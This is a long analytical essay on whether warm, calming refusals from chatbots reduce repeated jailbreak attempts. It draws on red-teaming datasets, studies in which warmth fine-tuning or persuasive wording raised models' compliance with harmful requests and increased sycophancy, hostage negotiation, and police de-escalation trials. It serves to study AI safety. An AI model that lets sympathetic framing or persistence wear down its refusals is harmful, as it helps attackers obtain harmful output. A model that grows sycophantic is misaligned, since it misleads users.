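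A calming reply can only prevent jailbreaks that would come after a refusal, so it can prevent a larger share of them when the model reliably refuses first attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and people make up to 20 attempts, about 33% of people eventually succeed, but only 2% succeed on the first attempt. A reply that made everyone stop after the first refusal would prevent 94% of the successes. If the model is weaker, with a 40% chance of success per attempt, and people make up to five attempts, about 92% of people eventually succeed and 40% succeed on the first attempt. The same reply would then prevent only 57% of the successes.

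Long runs of repeated requests often occur without any conflict with the model. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the same users' edit trees were 1.78 times as large for sexually explicit stories and similar material as for other stories. Among trees with no refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. Most of the extra persistence seems to have come from interest in the material, which the wording of a refusal does not reduce.

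## Red-teaming records and what tone does to the model

In ordinary chat logs, it is often hard to tell who is attempting a jailbreak and who only wants a better answer. In red-teaming, people are authorized to try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses, so everyone who takes part is known to be seeking forbidden output. Red-teaming records could therefore show how the tone of a refusal affects known attackers. But none of the main collections appears to include labels for the tone of refusals or random variation in it.

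### What the collections recorded

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic built one of the first large collections of red-teaming attempts, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The company recruited 324 Americans, mostly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. They rated their own success at the end of each attempt, and by those ratings about 35% of the attempts succeeded.

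The researchers randomly assigned workers to models of three sizes and four types, without telling them which they had. The hardest type to break generated 16 replies and showed only the two least harmful, and the researchers thought it often stayed harmless by being evasive. Someone could compare how long workers persisted against each type, but this would not isolate the effect of tone because the types also differed in how often attacks succeeded.

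The public files contain full transcripts, an anonymous number for each worker, the type of model and the success rating. A sample of 1,000 transcripts also has topic labels. The files don't label the tone of the replies, but a researcher could add that from the transcripts.

That is impossible with a collection that the data company Scale AI released in 2024. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues used experienced testers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, and each tester had 30 minutes to get the model to comply. They succeeded with 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on which of four defenses the model had, and a success took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The public set contains 2,912 messages from 537 conversations. All of these conversations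 succeeded, so the set includes no testers giving up. Scale AI also removed every model reply to keep sensitive information out of the release.

Public competitions have since drawn more people. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools, in 44 simulated settings. They competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded for the number of successful attacks, their speed, and being the first to break a target.

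Many other studies send each request only once, so a reply has no chance to change anyone's mind. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), researchers who study red-teaming told interviewers that red-teaming should take more account of longer, social exchanges.

### Paid to keep attacking

Paid testers are poor evidence of when people give up, because their pay and instructions affect how long they keep trying. In the 2025 competition, anyone who stopped after a sympathetic refusal lost a chance at a prize, and immediate feedback made it easy to try again. Scale AI's testers' job was to keep trying until they succeeded or ran out of time.

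Anthropic's workers had a more complicated incentive. Their pay encouraged them to give up quickly within a conversation but keep starting new ones, however kindly the model refused. On Mechanical Turk they earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 each, whether or not the attack worked. The instructions asked for four turns, but the researchers did not enforce this, and most conversations lasted one to four turns. A worker could therefore earn more per hour by abandoning a model that kept refusing and starting the next conversation. Some sent nearly the same message again and again.

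The red-team workers also had permission to attack the model. A reply such as "that makes me uncomfortable" works best on people who suspect they are doing something wrong, but these workers believed they were making AI safer. Ganguli and colleagues found that they enjoyed the task.

### Why people attack models

People who attack models on their own initiative are closer to the jailbreakers that a calming reply is meant for. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They looked for the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaks, and their interviewees included research scientists, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. A few worked on professional red teams, but most attacked models in their own time, and typically spent between 15 minutes and an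 afternoon on each attack.

Most interviewees red-teamed models for fun. One asked, "Does it need a purpose?" Many were curious about what the models could do, or wanted to expose their flaws because they worried about the harm the models might cause. Some wanted work in the field, and many mentioned the recognition they got from sharing results. One interviewee's post about a comic ChatGPT rewrite reached 100,000 people.

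A calming reply probably wouldn't affect most of these people, because they aren't upset. A curious person may treat an unusual refusal as one more thing to explore. For someone seeking recognition, a screenshot of a chatbot pleading for mercy could be as good as one of the forbidden output. Those who want to prove that safeguards fail would probably test a gentle refusal like any other, though an easy way to report flaws might satisfy some of them. People who are paid for results still need them after a calming reply.

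People playing for fun may be open to a redirect. When one interviewee didn't get a fight scene between two fictional characters, he had them sit in the woods and discuss their feelings instead, which he found much more entertaining. But he thought of the alternative himself, and it worked because it was funny, not soothing.

Grievance is the most plausible target for a calming reply. Inie and colleagues do not list it among their interviewees' motives, but an acknowledgment could calm someone who is angry after several refusals. Many such people, however, will be angry because the refusals were mistaken, and soothing them without correcting the mistake would quiet legitimate pushback. A calming reply is therefore hardest to make selective when the motive is grievance.

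People with criminal purposes vary widely. A fraudster who wants a convincing scam message needs the text and can get it from another model. Someone who asks in a rage how to hurt a former partner may no longer want to know an hour later, so even a short delay could matter. The interviews provide no evidence about either. All 28 interviewees described themselves as non-malicious, and the researchers acknowledge that few would have confessed to a crime. The researchers also chose not to count how many people held each motive, so nobody can use the study to estimate what share of attackers a calming reply might affect.

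### Attackers without feelings

Programs also attack models, and they have no feelings to calm. A program usually stops when it succeeds or reaches a set limit on steps or computing power, and a sympathetic reply doesn't change those conditions. If the attacking program is a language model that reads the refusals, their wording might affect what it writes next, but that effect would be specific to the program, and its operator could restart it. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that future work on defenses explore limits on how many requests a user can send, which would slow programs as well as people.

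In 2024, people were much better attackers than programs. Against three of the defenses in the Scale AI study, human testers succeeded with 52%, 75% and 88% of the requests, while six attack programs combined succeeded with 8%, 10% and 68%. The researchers caution that people and programs worked under different conditions. Language models have also improved greatly since then, so the gap has probably narrowed. As programs carry out more of the attacks, a defense that depends on the attacker's feelings will apply to a smaller share of them.

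### Reanalyzing the transcripts

Anthropic's transcripts could still provide some evidence on tone, even though nobody collected them for that purpose. The natural approach is to estimate the chance that a person gives up after each refusal, among those who have got that far. Call this chance *h*. A standard model for it is

log[*h* / (1 − *h*)] = *a* + *b* × *tone* + *c* × *severity* + *m* + *w*

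where *a* is a baseline that can differ from turn to turn, *tone* is 1 for a warm refusal and 0 for a flat one, *severity* is how harmful the request is, *m* is an adjustment for the model, and *w* is an adjustment for the person. The number of interest is *b*. If *b* is 0.2, warmth multiplies the odds of giving up by about 1.22.

A small effect adds up over a conversation. If 30% of people give up after each flat refusal, 17% are still trying after five refusals. With *b* at 0.2, about 34% give up after each warm refusal, and 12% are still trying after five.

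The analysis has to adjust for the person because about 50 workers made about 80% of the attempts. As in Kireyev's chat logs, a few prolific people could distort the result. The analysis also has to separate giving up from other reasons for stopping. A worker who stopped after getting harmful output had succeeded, and one who stopped after the fourth turn may only have been following instructions.

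Severity is harder to deal with, because a model's tone depends partly on the request. Li, Wang and colleagues found that sympathy is much more common in refusals of some kinds of harmful request than of others. In the invented example below, tone has no effect on whether people give up. Half of the people with a mild request give up after any refusal, compared with a fifth of those with a severe one, but most of the model's warm refusals are to severe requests.

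| Requests | Warm refusals | Gave up | Flat refusals | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild | 10 | 5 (50%) | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| 100 severe | 60 | 12 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| All 200 | 70 | 17 (24%) | 130 | 53 (41%) |

The last row makes warmth seem to encourage people to persist. Comparing mild requests with mild ones and severe with severe removes this false impression, but real requests don't fall neatly into two groups. Two questions about poison may get the same severity label even though one person mentions a grudge and the other mentions despair, and the model may answer the despairing person more gently. The workers also picked one of two replies at each turn. If the conversation continued from the reply they picked, they partly chose the tone themselves.

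Some workers sent near-copies of one message, which was a nuisance to the researchers but could make Kireyev's method of comparing near-identical requests usable here, wherever one copy got a warm refusal and another got a flat one. At the price he paid for labeling, the whole collection would cost about $12, or several times that if every reply needed its own label. The result would describe only crowdworkers talking to models from 2022, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

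### What warmth training does to the model

Most of the evidence on whether a softer tone makes the model itself easier to persuade comes from retraining models to be warm in general. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style with the same content, then trained five models on the rewrites. The work was first reported under a less cautious title, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

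The warm models made more errors on all four main tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, but it reached 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 when the user stated a false belief. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and the cold models did about as well as the originals or better.

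Ibrahim and colleagues measured resistance to harmful requests on AdvBench, a standard test of whether models refuse them. The warm models refused about as often as the originals, which suggests that warmth itself need not weaken refusals. But the researchers had deliberately included refusals in the training conversations, as one of six equally common types, so the models had been trained to decline warmly. A model trained only on sympathetic chat might do worse, and a refusal rate on a standard test does not show how well a model resists someone who keeps trying.

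Results from smaller models are less reassuring. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four models on warm rewrites and tested them with 300 harmful instructions. Two complied more often than before. Training on a well-known collection of empathetic conversations had a larger effect. One model went from complying with 40% of the instructions to 75%, and two others also complied more often.

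Cheung and Yang then tried something close to affective de-escalation. They rewrote the training conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the model was warm and de-escalating. All four models trained this way complied less often than the originals. However, making only the users disagreeable produced much of the safety gain without making the models warmer, so the benefit may come mainly from practice with difficult people. Another caveat is that the researchers chose disagreeableness because it worked best in a pilot with one of the four models and the same test, although the other three models improved too.

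Their example of a successful reply shows how the score can mislead. When asked how to torture someone, the retrained model apologized and wrote that it was not quite sure what the user meant. It invited the user to explain and wrote that it would be "more than happy to help you out with that." The reply counts as safe because it contains no harmful information, but it also contains no refusal, and a jailbreaker would read it as an invitation to try again.

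### A challenge to the warmth findings

Any retraining can damage a model, whatever tone it teaches. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this explains much of the harm others have blamed on warmth. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations, once with the original replies and once with warm rewrites. The original replies often did at least as much damage as the warm ones. One Llama model's score on math problems fell from 39% to 25% after training on the original replies but was 41% after training on the warm ones.

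They also measured how often each model responded safely to 700 risky prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Before training | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 84% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 87% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 90% | 89% | 86% |

Warm training did worse than neutral training for two models and better for one. With 700 prompts, a gap of three or four points could easily be chance, so only Llama's five-point gap stands out, and only slightly. Comparing the warm Qwen model only with the original would make warmth look responsible for a loss that neutral training also caused. Cheung and Yang's main comparison has this weakness because they did not train a version on the unaltered conversations.

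The challenge doesn't overturn the *Nature* results. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on cold rewrites as a control, which did little or no harm. But they used larger models and about a tenth as many conversations, both of which could have made general damage less likely. Shi and colleagues also found that applying warmth everywhere did more harm on some tasks than matching the tone to the task. Retraining and warmth probably each cause some of the harm, in proportions that vary from model to model.

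Another result from Shi and colleagues suggests that successfully calming people may have an unexpected drawback. They added emotional remarks to their test prompts and found that happy ones led to the lowest share of safe responses, or tied for it, in all six versions of the models they tested. For the original Llama model, the share fell by 6.5 points. Angry and desperate remarks made the DeepSeek models safer, by 4 to 7.5 points. If this holds in real conversations, a warm refusal that puts a jailbreaker in a good mood could make the next attempt slightly easier. But the researchers wrote the remarks themselves, and adding a cheerful phrase to a prompt only crudely imitates a real change of mood.

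Social framing can change what models agree to. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, reports that persuasive wording raised three models' compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%.

All of these studies changed the whole model or the user's message. None added a sentence of sympathy to a single refusal and then checked whether the same model complied with the next request. Researchers could test this without human participants by taking a conversation that ends in a refusal, writing the refusal in flat, warm, questioning and uneasy versions, and having a program send the same next message after each. A program suits this test because it has no feelings, so the refusal's tone wouldn't change its follow-up. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140 attempts per version, by the same formula as for the Stanford trial. The attempts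 would have to cover many different requests, since repeating a few would mostly measure how the model handles those few.

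## What hostage negotiation and other crisis work have shown

Police negotiators and psychiatric nurses have long tried to calm people down, hoping this would stop them from doing something dangerous. Researchers have studied some of this work in real incidents and have run randomized trials of training in similar methods for patrol officers.

The New York City police began negotiating with hostage-takers in the early 1970s, after the killings at the 1972 Munich Olympics and some disastrous sieges in New York. Webster (2004), a Canadian police psychologist, writes that the FBI later decided "hostage negotiation" was the wrong name, because most callouts involved people in crisis who had taken no hostages. Police academies then built their courses around listening skills borrowed from counseling.

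### The stairway

The FBI's method is the Behavioral Change Stairway Model. Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano (2005), in *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation*, describe five stages, which negotiators climb in order without abandoning the earlier ones:

1. Active listening: the negotiator draws the person out and shows that they have been paying attention.
2. Empathy: the negotiator understands the person's situation and feelings, and conveys this.
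3. Rapport: the person starts to trust the negotiator.
4. Influence: the person becomes willing to consider the negotiator's suggestions.
5. Behavioral change: the person comes out, puts down the weapon or steps back from the edge.

Suppose a man has locked himself in his apartment with a knife after losing his job, and says, "Nineteen years, and they told me by email." The negotiator could repeat his last words, "By email" (mirroring), restate his point, "Nobody even told you in person" (paraphrasing), or name the feeling, "You sound humiliated" (emotion labeling). An "uh-huh" or an open question such as "What happened then?" keeps him talking. The negotiator can give any of these replies without asking him to do anything or agreeing that he was right to pick up the knife.

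Negotiators calm people first because strong emotion interferes with reasoning. Grubb (2023), in *Effective Police Negotiation*, cites experiments in which anxious people looked through their options haphazardly and chose one without considering the rest. Very distressed people also put immediate relief ahead of their other goals. A person who gets a sensible offer in the first five minutes may therefore be unable to weigh it.

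Trainers also discourage early problem-solving because the stated demand may not be the real one. *Assessment of Hostage Situations and Their Perpetrators* (Ireland, 2017) gives the example of a father who takes his child hostage and demands more contact. If he is really distressed that his former partner makes every decision without him, arranging more contact could make things worse, because he might conclude that the police weren't listening either.

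### Evidence from role-play and success rates

Grubb writes that negotiation has often developed from anecdote and observation, with little research on actual deployments, and that nobody has yet validated a model of what works. Some of the better-known studies measure only whether negotiators use the skills.

Van Hasselt, Baker and colleagues (2006), in *Crisis (Hostage) Negotiation Training*, had 45 FBI agents negotiate in a role-play before and after the bureau's two-week course. Afterwards, the agents used nearly all of the listening skills more often and made fewer attempts to solve the problem. This shows that the course taught the skills it was meant to teach, but not whether those skills end sieges, because the hostage-takers were acting. Poorboy and Quinby (2026), in *The aspirin of crisis negotiation*, analyzed feedback from 63 expert judges on 22 teams at an annual negotiation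 competition. Their study has the same limitation.

Ireland cites an estimate that negotiation succeeds 80% to 95% of the time, while 78% of armed assaults end in injury or death. But police tend to send in an armed team when talking has failed or the danger is extreme, so the assaults include the worst cases. The negotiation success rate also includes people who would have come out by themselves once they were tired or sober, so it is weak evidence of how much the negotiator's tone contributed.

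### Recordings of real negotiations

Webster collected tapes of 15 experienced negotiators talking to barricaded people across Canada, and checked each of the negotiators' turns for a listening skill. He expected to find one in at least 25% of turns and found one in 13%. Two thirds of those were "uh-huh", "I see" or similar. By his percentages, skills such as paraphrasing and naming feelings therefore appeared in only about 4% of turns, although he puts the figure at 6%. The rest of the time, the negotiators asked questions, explained, advised, confronted and warned.

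All of these incidents nevertheless ended well. A few well-timed sentences of empathy may be enough, or the good outcomes may have had another cause. The tapes can't show which, because Webster had no failed negotiations for comparison. He also did all the rating himself and relied on police to choose which tapes to send.

Studies that do compare good and bad outcomes disagree. *Understanding the Communication Dynamics Inherent to Police Hostage and Crisis Negotiation* (Grubb, 2021) describes two that measured how closely negotiators and the people they spoke to matched each other's language style, which researchers treat as a sign of rapport. Taylor and Thomas found more matching in successful negotiations. Rogan found more matching in cases that ended in suicide than in surrender, and suggested that negotiators may try harder to connect when they think someone is about to die. If so, rapport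 could look harmful in the records even if it helped, as gentle refusals can in chat logs.

Other researchers have studied recordings remark by remark to see what each one led to. *A Cry for "Help"?* (Sikveland and Stokoe, 2023), which covers 14 British cases lasting 31 hours in total, reports that suicidal people typically rejected offers of "help". Negotiators made progress when they proposed to get matters "sorted out", or pointed to something the person could do for themselves. An earlier paper, *Should police negotiators ask to 'talk' or 'speak' to persons in crisis?* (Sikveland and Stokoe, 2019), reports that people were more likely to openly reject proposals to "talk" than proposals to "speak".

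Official guidance tells negotiators not to challenge a person in crisis, but *Overcoming Suicidal Persons' Resistance Using Productive Communicative Challenges during Police Crisis Negotiations* (2020) describes cases in which questioning someone's reasoning led to a positive shift. According to Grubb, these challenges worked when they built on what the person had already said and failed when the person could easily refute them.

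These phrases were not randomly assigned, and a negotiator may save a challenge until the person is already wavering. Still, the recordings suggest that kind words don't all work equally well. "I'm here to help" sounds warm, but it is close to wording that suicidal people repeatedly rejected.

### Asking first or listening first

The stairway's strict order is also in doubt. In a survey of 84 negotiators from 14 countries, reported by CREST, a British center for security research, 78% said they had sometimes changed a person's behavior early on while skipping one or more stages. Ireland likewise describes the steps as flexible and says that negotiators may skip some.

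Researchers at the University of Twente then tested the order in an experiment. Participants imagined standing on the edge of a bridge, contemplating suicide, while a negotiator sent them prewritten text messages. The negotiator either worked through empathy, rapport and trust before asking them to climb back over the fence, or asked first and built the relationship afterward. In the first group 55% agreed, compared with 32% of those asked immediately. *Theory in practice*, a presentation of the same study, reports 94 participants. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point difference runs from roughly 3 to 43 points.

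This experiment is the closest that negotiation research comes to a controlled test of warmth in text messages, and its results favor warmth. But participants who were asked later had also read more messages, so time may explain some of the difference, and participants were only imagining despair. In *Temporal Dynamics of Behavioural Change in Crisis Negotiation*, the master's thesis behind the experiment, van der Klok (2023) calls for a comparison with face-to-face negotiation and for research on whether early requests can do harm.

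A chatbot that receives a forbidden request has to decline in its first reply, before it has built any relationship, so a warm refusal resembles the version of the experiment in which the negotiator's request came first. In that version, the negotiator also expressed unease, telling people "I get really frightened when I see you" on the wrong side of the fence. No group received the request without that sentence, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The early request did no visible damage, since both groups ended with medium to high levels of trust.

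### Trials of police training

Stronger evidence comes from training ordinary officers to defuse tense encounters. *Reassessing Police De-Escalation Training* (Engel and Cherkauskas, 2026) found eight evaluations that measured officers' behavior in the field and had a suitable comparison group. All were randomized trials except the studies in Cincinnati and Camden.

| City | Officers | Use of force | Injuries to the public | Injuries to officers |
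|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 2,070 | 23% lower | Not measured | 48% lower |
| Indianapolis | 1,563 | 20% lower | 25% lower | No effect |
| Louisville | 1,049 | 28% lower | 26% lower | 36% lower |
| Camden | 432 | 40% lower | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cincinnati | 893 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fayetteville and Tucson | 451 | No effect | Not measured | Not measured |
| Virginia Beach | 294 | No effect | Not measured | Not measured |
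| Tempe | 216 | No overall effect | 58% lower | No effect |

Half of the studies found less force after training. Engel helped run three of the studies, in Louisville, Indianapolis and Cincinnati. The Camden result is the least certain of the four reductions. The study compared the department with others in New Jersey, and an analysis of individual officers found no significant effect on serious force. The city had also recently dissolved and replaced its police department.

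In Louisville and Indianapolis, the researchers used a stepped-wedge design. The National Policing Institute's *Building the Evidence Base on De-escalation Training for Law Enforcement* explains that every district starts untrained, and districts are then trained one after another in random order. This lets a department train everyone while researchers compare trained districts with those still waiting. But there were few districts to randomize. Louisville had nine patrol divisions, according to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-Escalation Training*, so an unrelated change in one or two of them could have affected the result.

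Soothing words were only part of what these officers learned. The program in Louisville, Indianapolis and Camden has seven modules. One covers communication, and others cover decision-making, safety tactics and stepping in when a colleague goes too far. The Chicago program taught officers to consider other explanations for what they saw before they reacted. Officers also decide when to use force, so force may have fallen because they waited longer before grabbing someone, whether or not that person had calmed down.

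Two of the trials looked at how officers talked, which makes them the most relevant to the wording of refusals. For *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication* (McLean, Bussey and colleagues, 2026), researchers watched body-camera footage from Virginia Beach. Trained officers communicated better but used force as often as untrained ones. McLean and colleagues conclude that better communication is less closely linked to the use of force than the theory behind the training assumes. In Tempe, researchers compared 109 trained officers with 107 untrained ones. The trained officers used more de-escalation and more often left people satisfied, according to CNA's *The Design, Delivery, and Evaluation of Police De-escalation Training* (2024), but total force did not fall.

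As with ratings of refusals, people can prefer how someone speaks to them without behaving any differently. But the null results don't rule out an effect. Nix points out in *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* that force is rare and depends on much besides communication. Trials with 200 or 300 officers could easily miss a 20% reduction, and the three randomized trials that found less force each had more than 1,000. Sample size doesn't explain all the null results, since Cincinnati trained 893 officers and saw no change.

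Broader evidence is also inconclusive. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies of police reforms, more than half of them about body cameras. Use of force was 11% lower with reform, but the 95% interval ran from 25% lower to 5% higher. The National Policing Institute's *Slowing It Down* reports no consistent overall decline in the use of force after New Jersey required de-escalation training statewide.

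### Psychiatric wards and nursing homes

Mental health staff have taught verbal de-escalation for decades. Grubb lists ten principles for dealing with agitated patients, which include listening closely, identifying what the patient wants and feels, being concise, setting clear limits and offering choices. Because staff are expected to set limits, a firm refusal is compatible with clinical de-escalation. Hardly anyone has tested whether verbal de-escalation works.

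*De-escalation techniques for psychosis-induced aggression or agitation*, a review by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, found no qualifying randomized trials among 345 records up to April 2016. The reviewers suggest that cost, ethical concerns and the difficulty of recruiting patients may explain why there were none.

A second review, Cochrane's *Using de-escalation to prevent violence in aggressive people*, covered studies of other adults in care up to September 2017 and found one finished trial. It took place in 16 French nursing homes, with 306 residents who had dementia and an average age of 86. Three months after staff training, the residents' agitation had improved by 5.7 points more than in the comparison homes, on a scale from 29 to 203. Verbal aggression improved slightly, but physical aggression did not, and two other scales showed no difference. Cochrane rated this evidence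 as very low quality. People with advanced dementia also differ greatly from people who try to jailbreak AI systems.

These reviews are nearly a decade old, and later trials may exist. Even so, clinicians' use of calming language is weak support for putting it into a chatbot.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Police surround a building before the negotiator starts work, so the person inside can't leave to look for an easier negotiator. Delay usually helps the police because emotions subside. Webster's incidents lasted about three hours on average. A jailbreaker can close the window and start again without penalty. Delay also helps the jailbreaker, because a chatbot that keeps one talking all night has allowed hundreds of attempts.

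Negotiators can also trade, for instance by sending in cigarettes in the hope of a concession. A chatbot can offer a harmless substitute, but it can't hand over some of the forbidden output as a reward for good behavior. Negotiators also have an armed team outside, so a surrender reflects the threat of force as well as the conversation. A chatbot company can usually do no more than close an account, and the user can open another or go to a competitor.

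The stairway depends on trust in another human being, an idea it takes from psychotherapy. Grubb cites an analysis of 24 studies that found a correlation of 0.26 between the therapist-client bond and how well therapy went, which means the bond explains about 7% of the variation in outcomes. If a relationship with a willing client explains so little, one sympathetic sentence from a machine to an unwilling user probably explains less.

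### Wanting to be heard and wanting a thing

The most useful idea from negotiators is the distinction between expressive and instrumental aims. Someone with an expressive aim wants to vent distress or be heard, and may not care much about the stated demand. Someone with an instrumental aim wants to get a particular thing, such as money or a getaway car. Ireland treats these as ends of a continuum, since a man who plans for weeks to take his former partner hostage may be acting out of grief.

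Most of what negotiators know concerns people with expressive aims. Grubb's collected figures show that suicide threats featured in 51% of English callouts, and that 59% of Scottish callouts involved a threat to the person's own life. Every person on Webster's tapes had an expressive aim. Most jailbreakers seem to have more instrumental aims. They want a particular output, and the hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were mostly having fun. The argument for calming people first is that strong emotion has impaired their reasoning, which isn't true of a cheerful person who keeps rewording a prompt.

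Negotiators change their approach for people with other aims. Grubb suggests that pressure may suit some hostage-takers, while kindness is better for people in crisis. For hostile perpetrators who show little remorse, Ireland advises against discussing right and wrong and recommends explaining what they would gain by giving up. This advice is professional judgment that no trial has tested, but it is a reason to doubt that a question like "Why do you want this?" would dissuade a determined attacker, who has little to gain by stopping.

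The comparison with crisis work fits best for people whose request is a way of venting, such as, perhaps, someone who asks in a rage how to hurt a former partner. A reply that clearly declines and then names the anger could give them a chance to tell somebody what happened. Even if this worked, it would only slightly reduce the total number of repeated attempts the company sees. For example, if people who are venting made a tenth of all repeated attempts, and such a reply halved theirs without affecting anyone else's, the total would fall by 5%. Nobody has measured the real share.

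Some listening skills could also help people who have been wrongly refused, because negotiators use listening to gather information as well as to calm people. When the bookshop customer protests that she only wants to know whether the novel will upset her friend, a good paraphrase would be "You don't need the ending, just whether it deals with suicide." The chatbot would then have found its mistake and could answer. A jailbreaker could invent a widowed friend too, and Ireland warns that negotiators often can't trust what a hostile person tells them. Being fooled by a question about a novel would do almost no harm, but being fooled by a request for a computer virus could do a great deal.

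The advice to postpone solutions suits this customer poorly. She can weigh an answer and has already said what she needs, so three messages acknowledging her frustration would only make it worse.

### Surrender as the measure of success

Negotiators count an incident as a success when the person surrenders or leaves safely and nobody is hurt, whether or not the person had a just grievance. Ireland mentions prisoners who take staff hostage to bargain for better living conditions. Their conditions may be intolerable, but if the prisoners release the staff and return to the same cells, the negotiation still counts as a success.

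That is a reasonable standard in a siege, because taking a hostage is unacceptable no matter how good the complaint is. Some negotiators also use motivational interviewing, a counseling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing, but they too have decided beforehand what the change should be. A user who objects to a mistaken refusal has only asked again, without threatening anyone. If a chatbot company adopted the negotiators' standard along with their techniques, it would count it as a success when the bookshop customer gave up and bought her friend the wrong book.

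## Persuasion and deterrence experiments

Experiments on internet users may be a better guide to jailbreakers' behavior than sieges are, because jailbreakers sit alone at a screen and can leave with one click. Researchers have randomly varied the messages shown to people who posted hate speech or tried to enter a dubious pornography site, and recorded what those people did next. Other researchers have measured how well chatbots change opinions. An older theory predicts that forbidding something can make people want it more.

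### Reactance

Psychological reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that a person feels is under threat. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) describes a four-part causal chain in which people believe they are free to do something, perceive a threat to that freedom, feel reactance, and try to get the freedom back. They can do this directly by doing the forbidden thing. They can also disparage whoever threatened them, according to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*. A bookshop customer might therefore try to trick a chatbot that won't reveal the murderer's name, or call it useless.

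The wording of the refusal should affect how strongly the customer reacts. "I can't tell you that" blocks one request, while "You shouldn't want to know how a book ends" also tells the customer what to want. That threatens a second freedom and should provoke more resistance. A warm refusal should provoke less if the customer believes the sympathy is sincere. To measure how threatening a message feels, *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "The message tried to manipulate me." A user who recognizes sympathy as a tactic would agree. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) found that humor, another way to soften a message, lowered reactance when people thought it was funny but also raised it by a separate route.

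These effects are real but small. *Message effects on psychological reactance* pooled 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 and found a correlation of 0.20 between controlling language and reactance. The correlation between reactance and persuasion was −0.23. If wording mattered only through reactance, multiplying the two would give its correlation with persuasion:

0.20 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05

A correlation that small is roughly equivalent to 23% of people persisting after a controlling refusal instead of 20% after a gentle one.

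Studies of reactance mostly concern advice, which is a reason not to rely on this estimate. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies with 10,658 participants, all on personal health topics such as smoking and drinking. It notes that earlier research disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion. A smoker who resents a leaflet can still light a cigarette, but a person whose request a chatbot refuses has lost the option and can regain it only by trying again or going elsewhere. Reactance could therefore have more effect on persistence than on health habits. It also depends on people believing they were entitled to what they asked for, so it may be strongest after a mistaken refusal.

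### Warnings at the door of a pornography site

Jeremy Prichard, a professor of criminal law at the University of Tasmania, has run three randomized trials with colleagues on people who were about to do something dubious. The researchers built a working bodybuilding website, GetFit, and advertised it to young Australian men on social media. They placed fake advertisements for other sites among its articles. Anyone who clicked on one went either straight to the advertised site's landing page or first to a full-screen warning, which they could click past. The researchers recorded who then clicked "enter", which led only to a false notice that the site was down for maintenance. The visitors did not know they were in an experiment.

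In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) advertised "barely legal" pornography, which served as a lawful stand-in for sexual images of children, and compared four warnings with no warning. The wording, which CrimeSolutions reproduces, was unemotional. One warning said that viewing the material "may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest", and another that police may obtain IP addresses, which can identify an internet connection. A third said health professionals believe the material might lead viewers to become aroused by children, and the fourth said they believe the people shown might suffer long-term distress.

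For *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022), Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. One group saw a written warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Another saw the same text with a nine-second cartoon of a man being arrested. For *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues returned to "barely legal" pornography and compared a deterrent warning with therapeutic messages like those charities use to encourage people to seek anonymous help. Some of the rates below are calculated from the published odds ratios.

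| Trial | Message | People | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 100 | 73% |
| 2021 | May be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 48% |
| 2021 | Police may trace users | 81 | 51% |
| 2021 | Harm to viewers or to those shown (two groups) | 139 | Up to 62% |
| 2022 | None | 102 | 60% |
| 2022 | Sharing is a crime | 177 | 43% |
| 2022 | Sharing is a crime, with cartoon | 249 | 38% |
| 2024 | None | 100 | About 73% |
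| 2024 | Deterrent, with image | 117 | 35% |
| 2024 | Therapeutic | 120 | 40% |
| 2024 | Therapeutic, with image | 137 | 47% |

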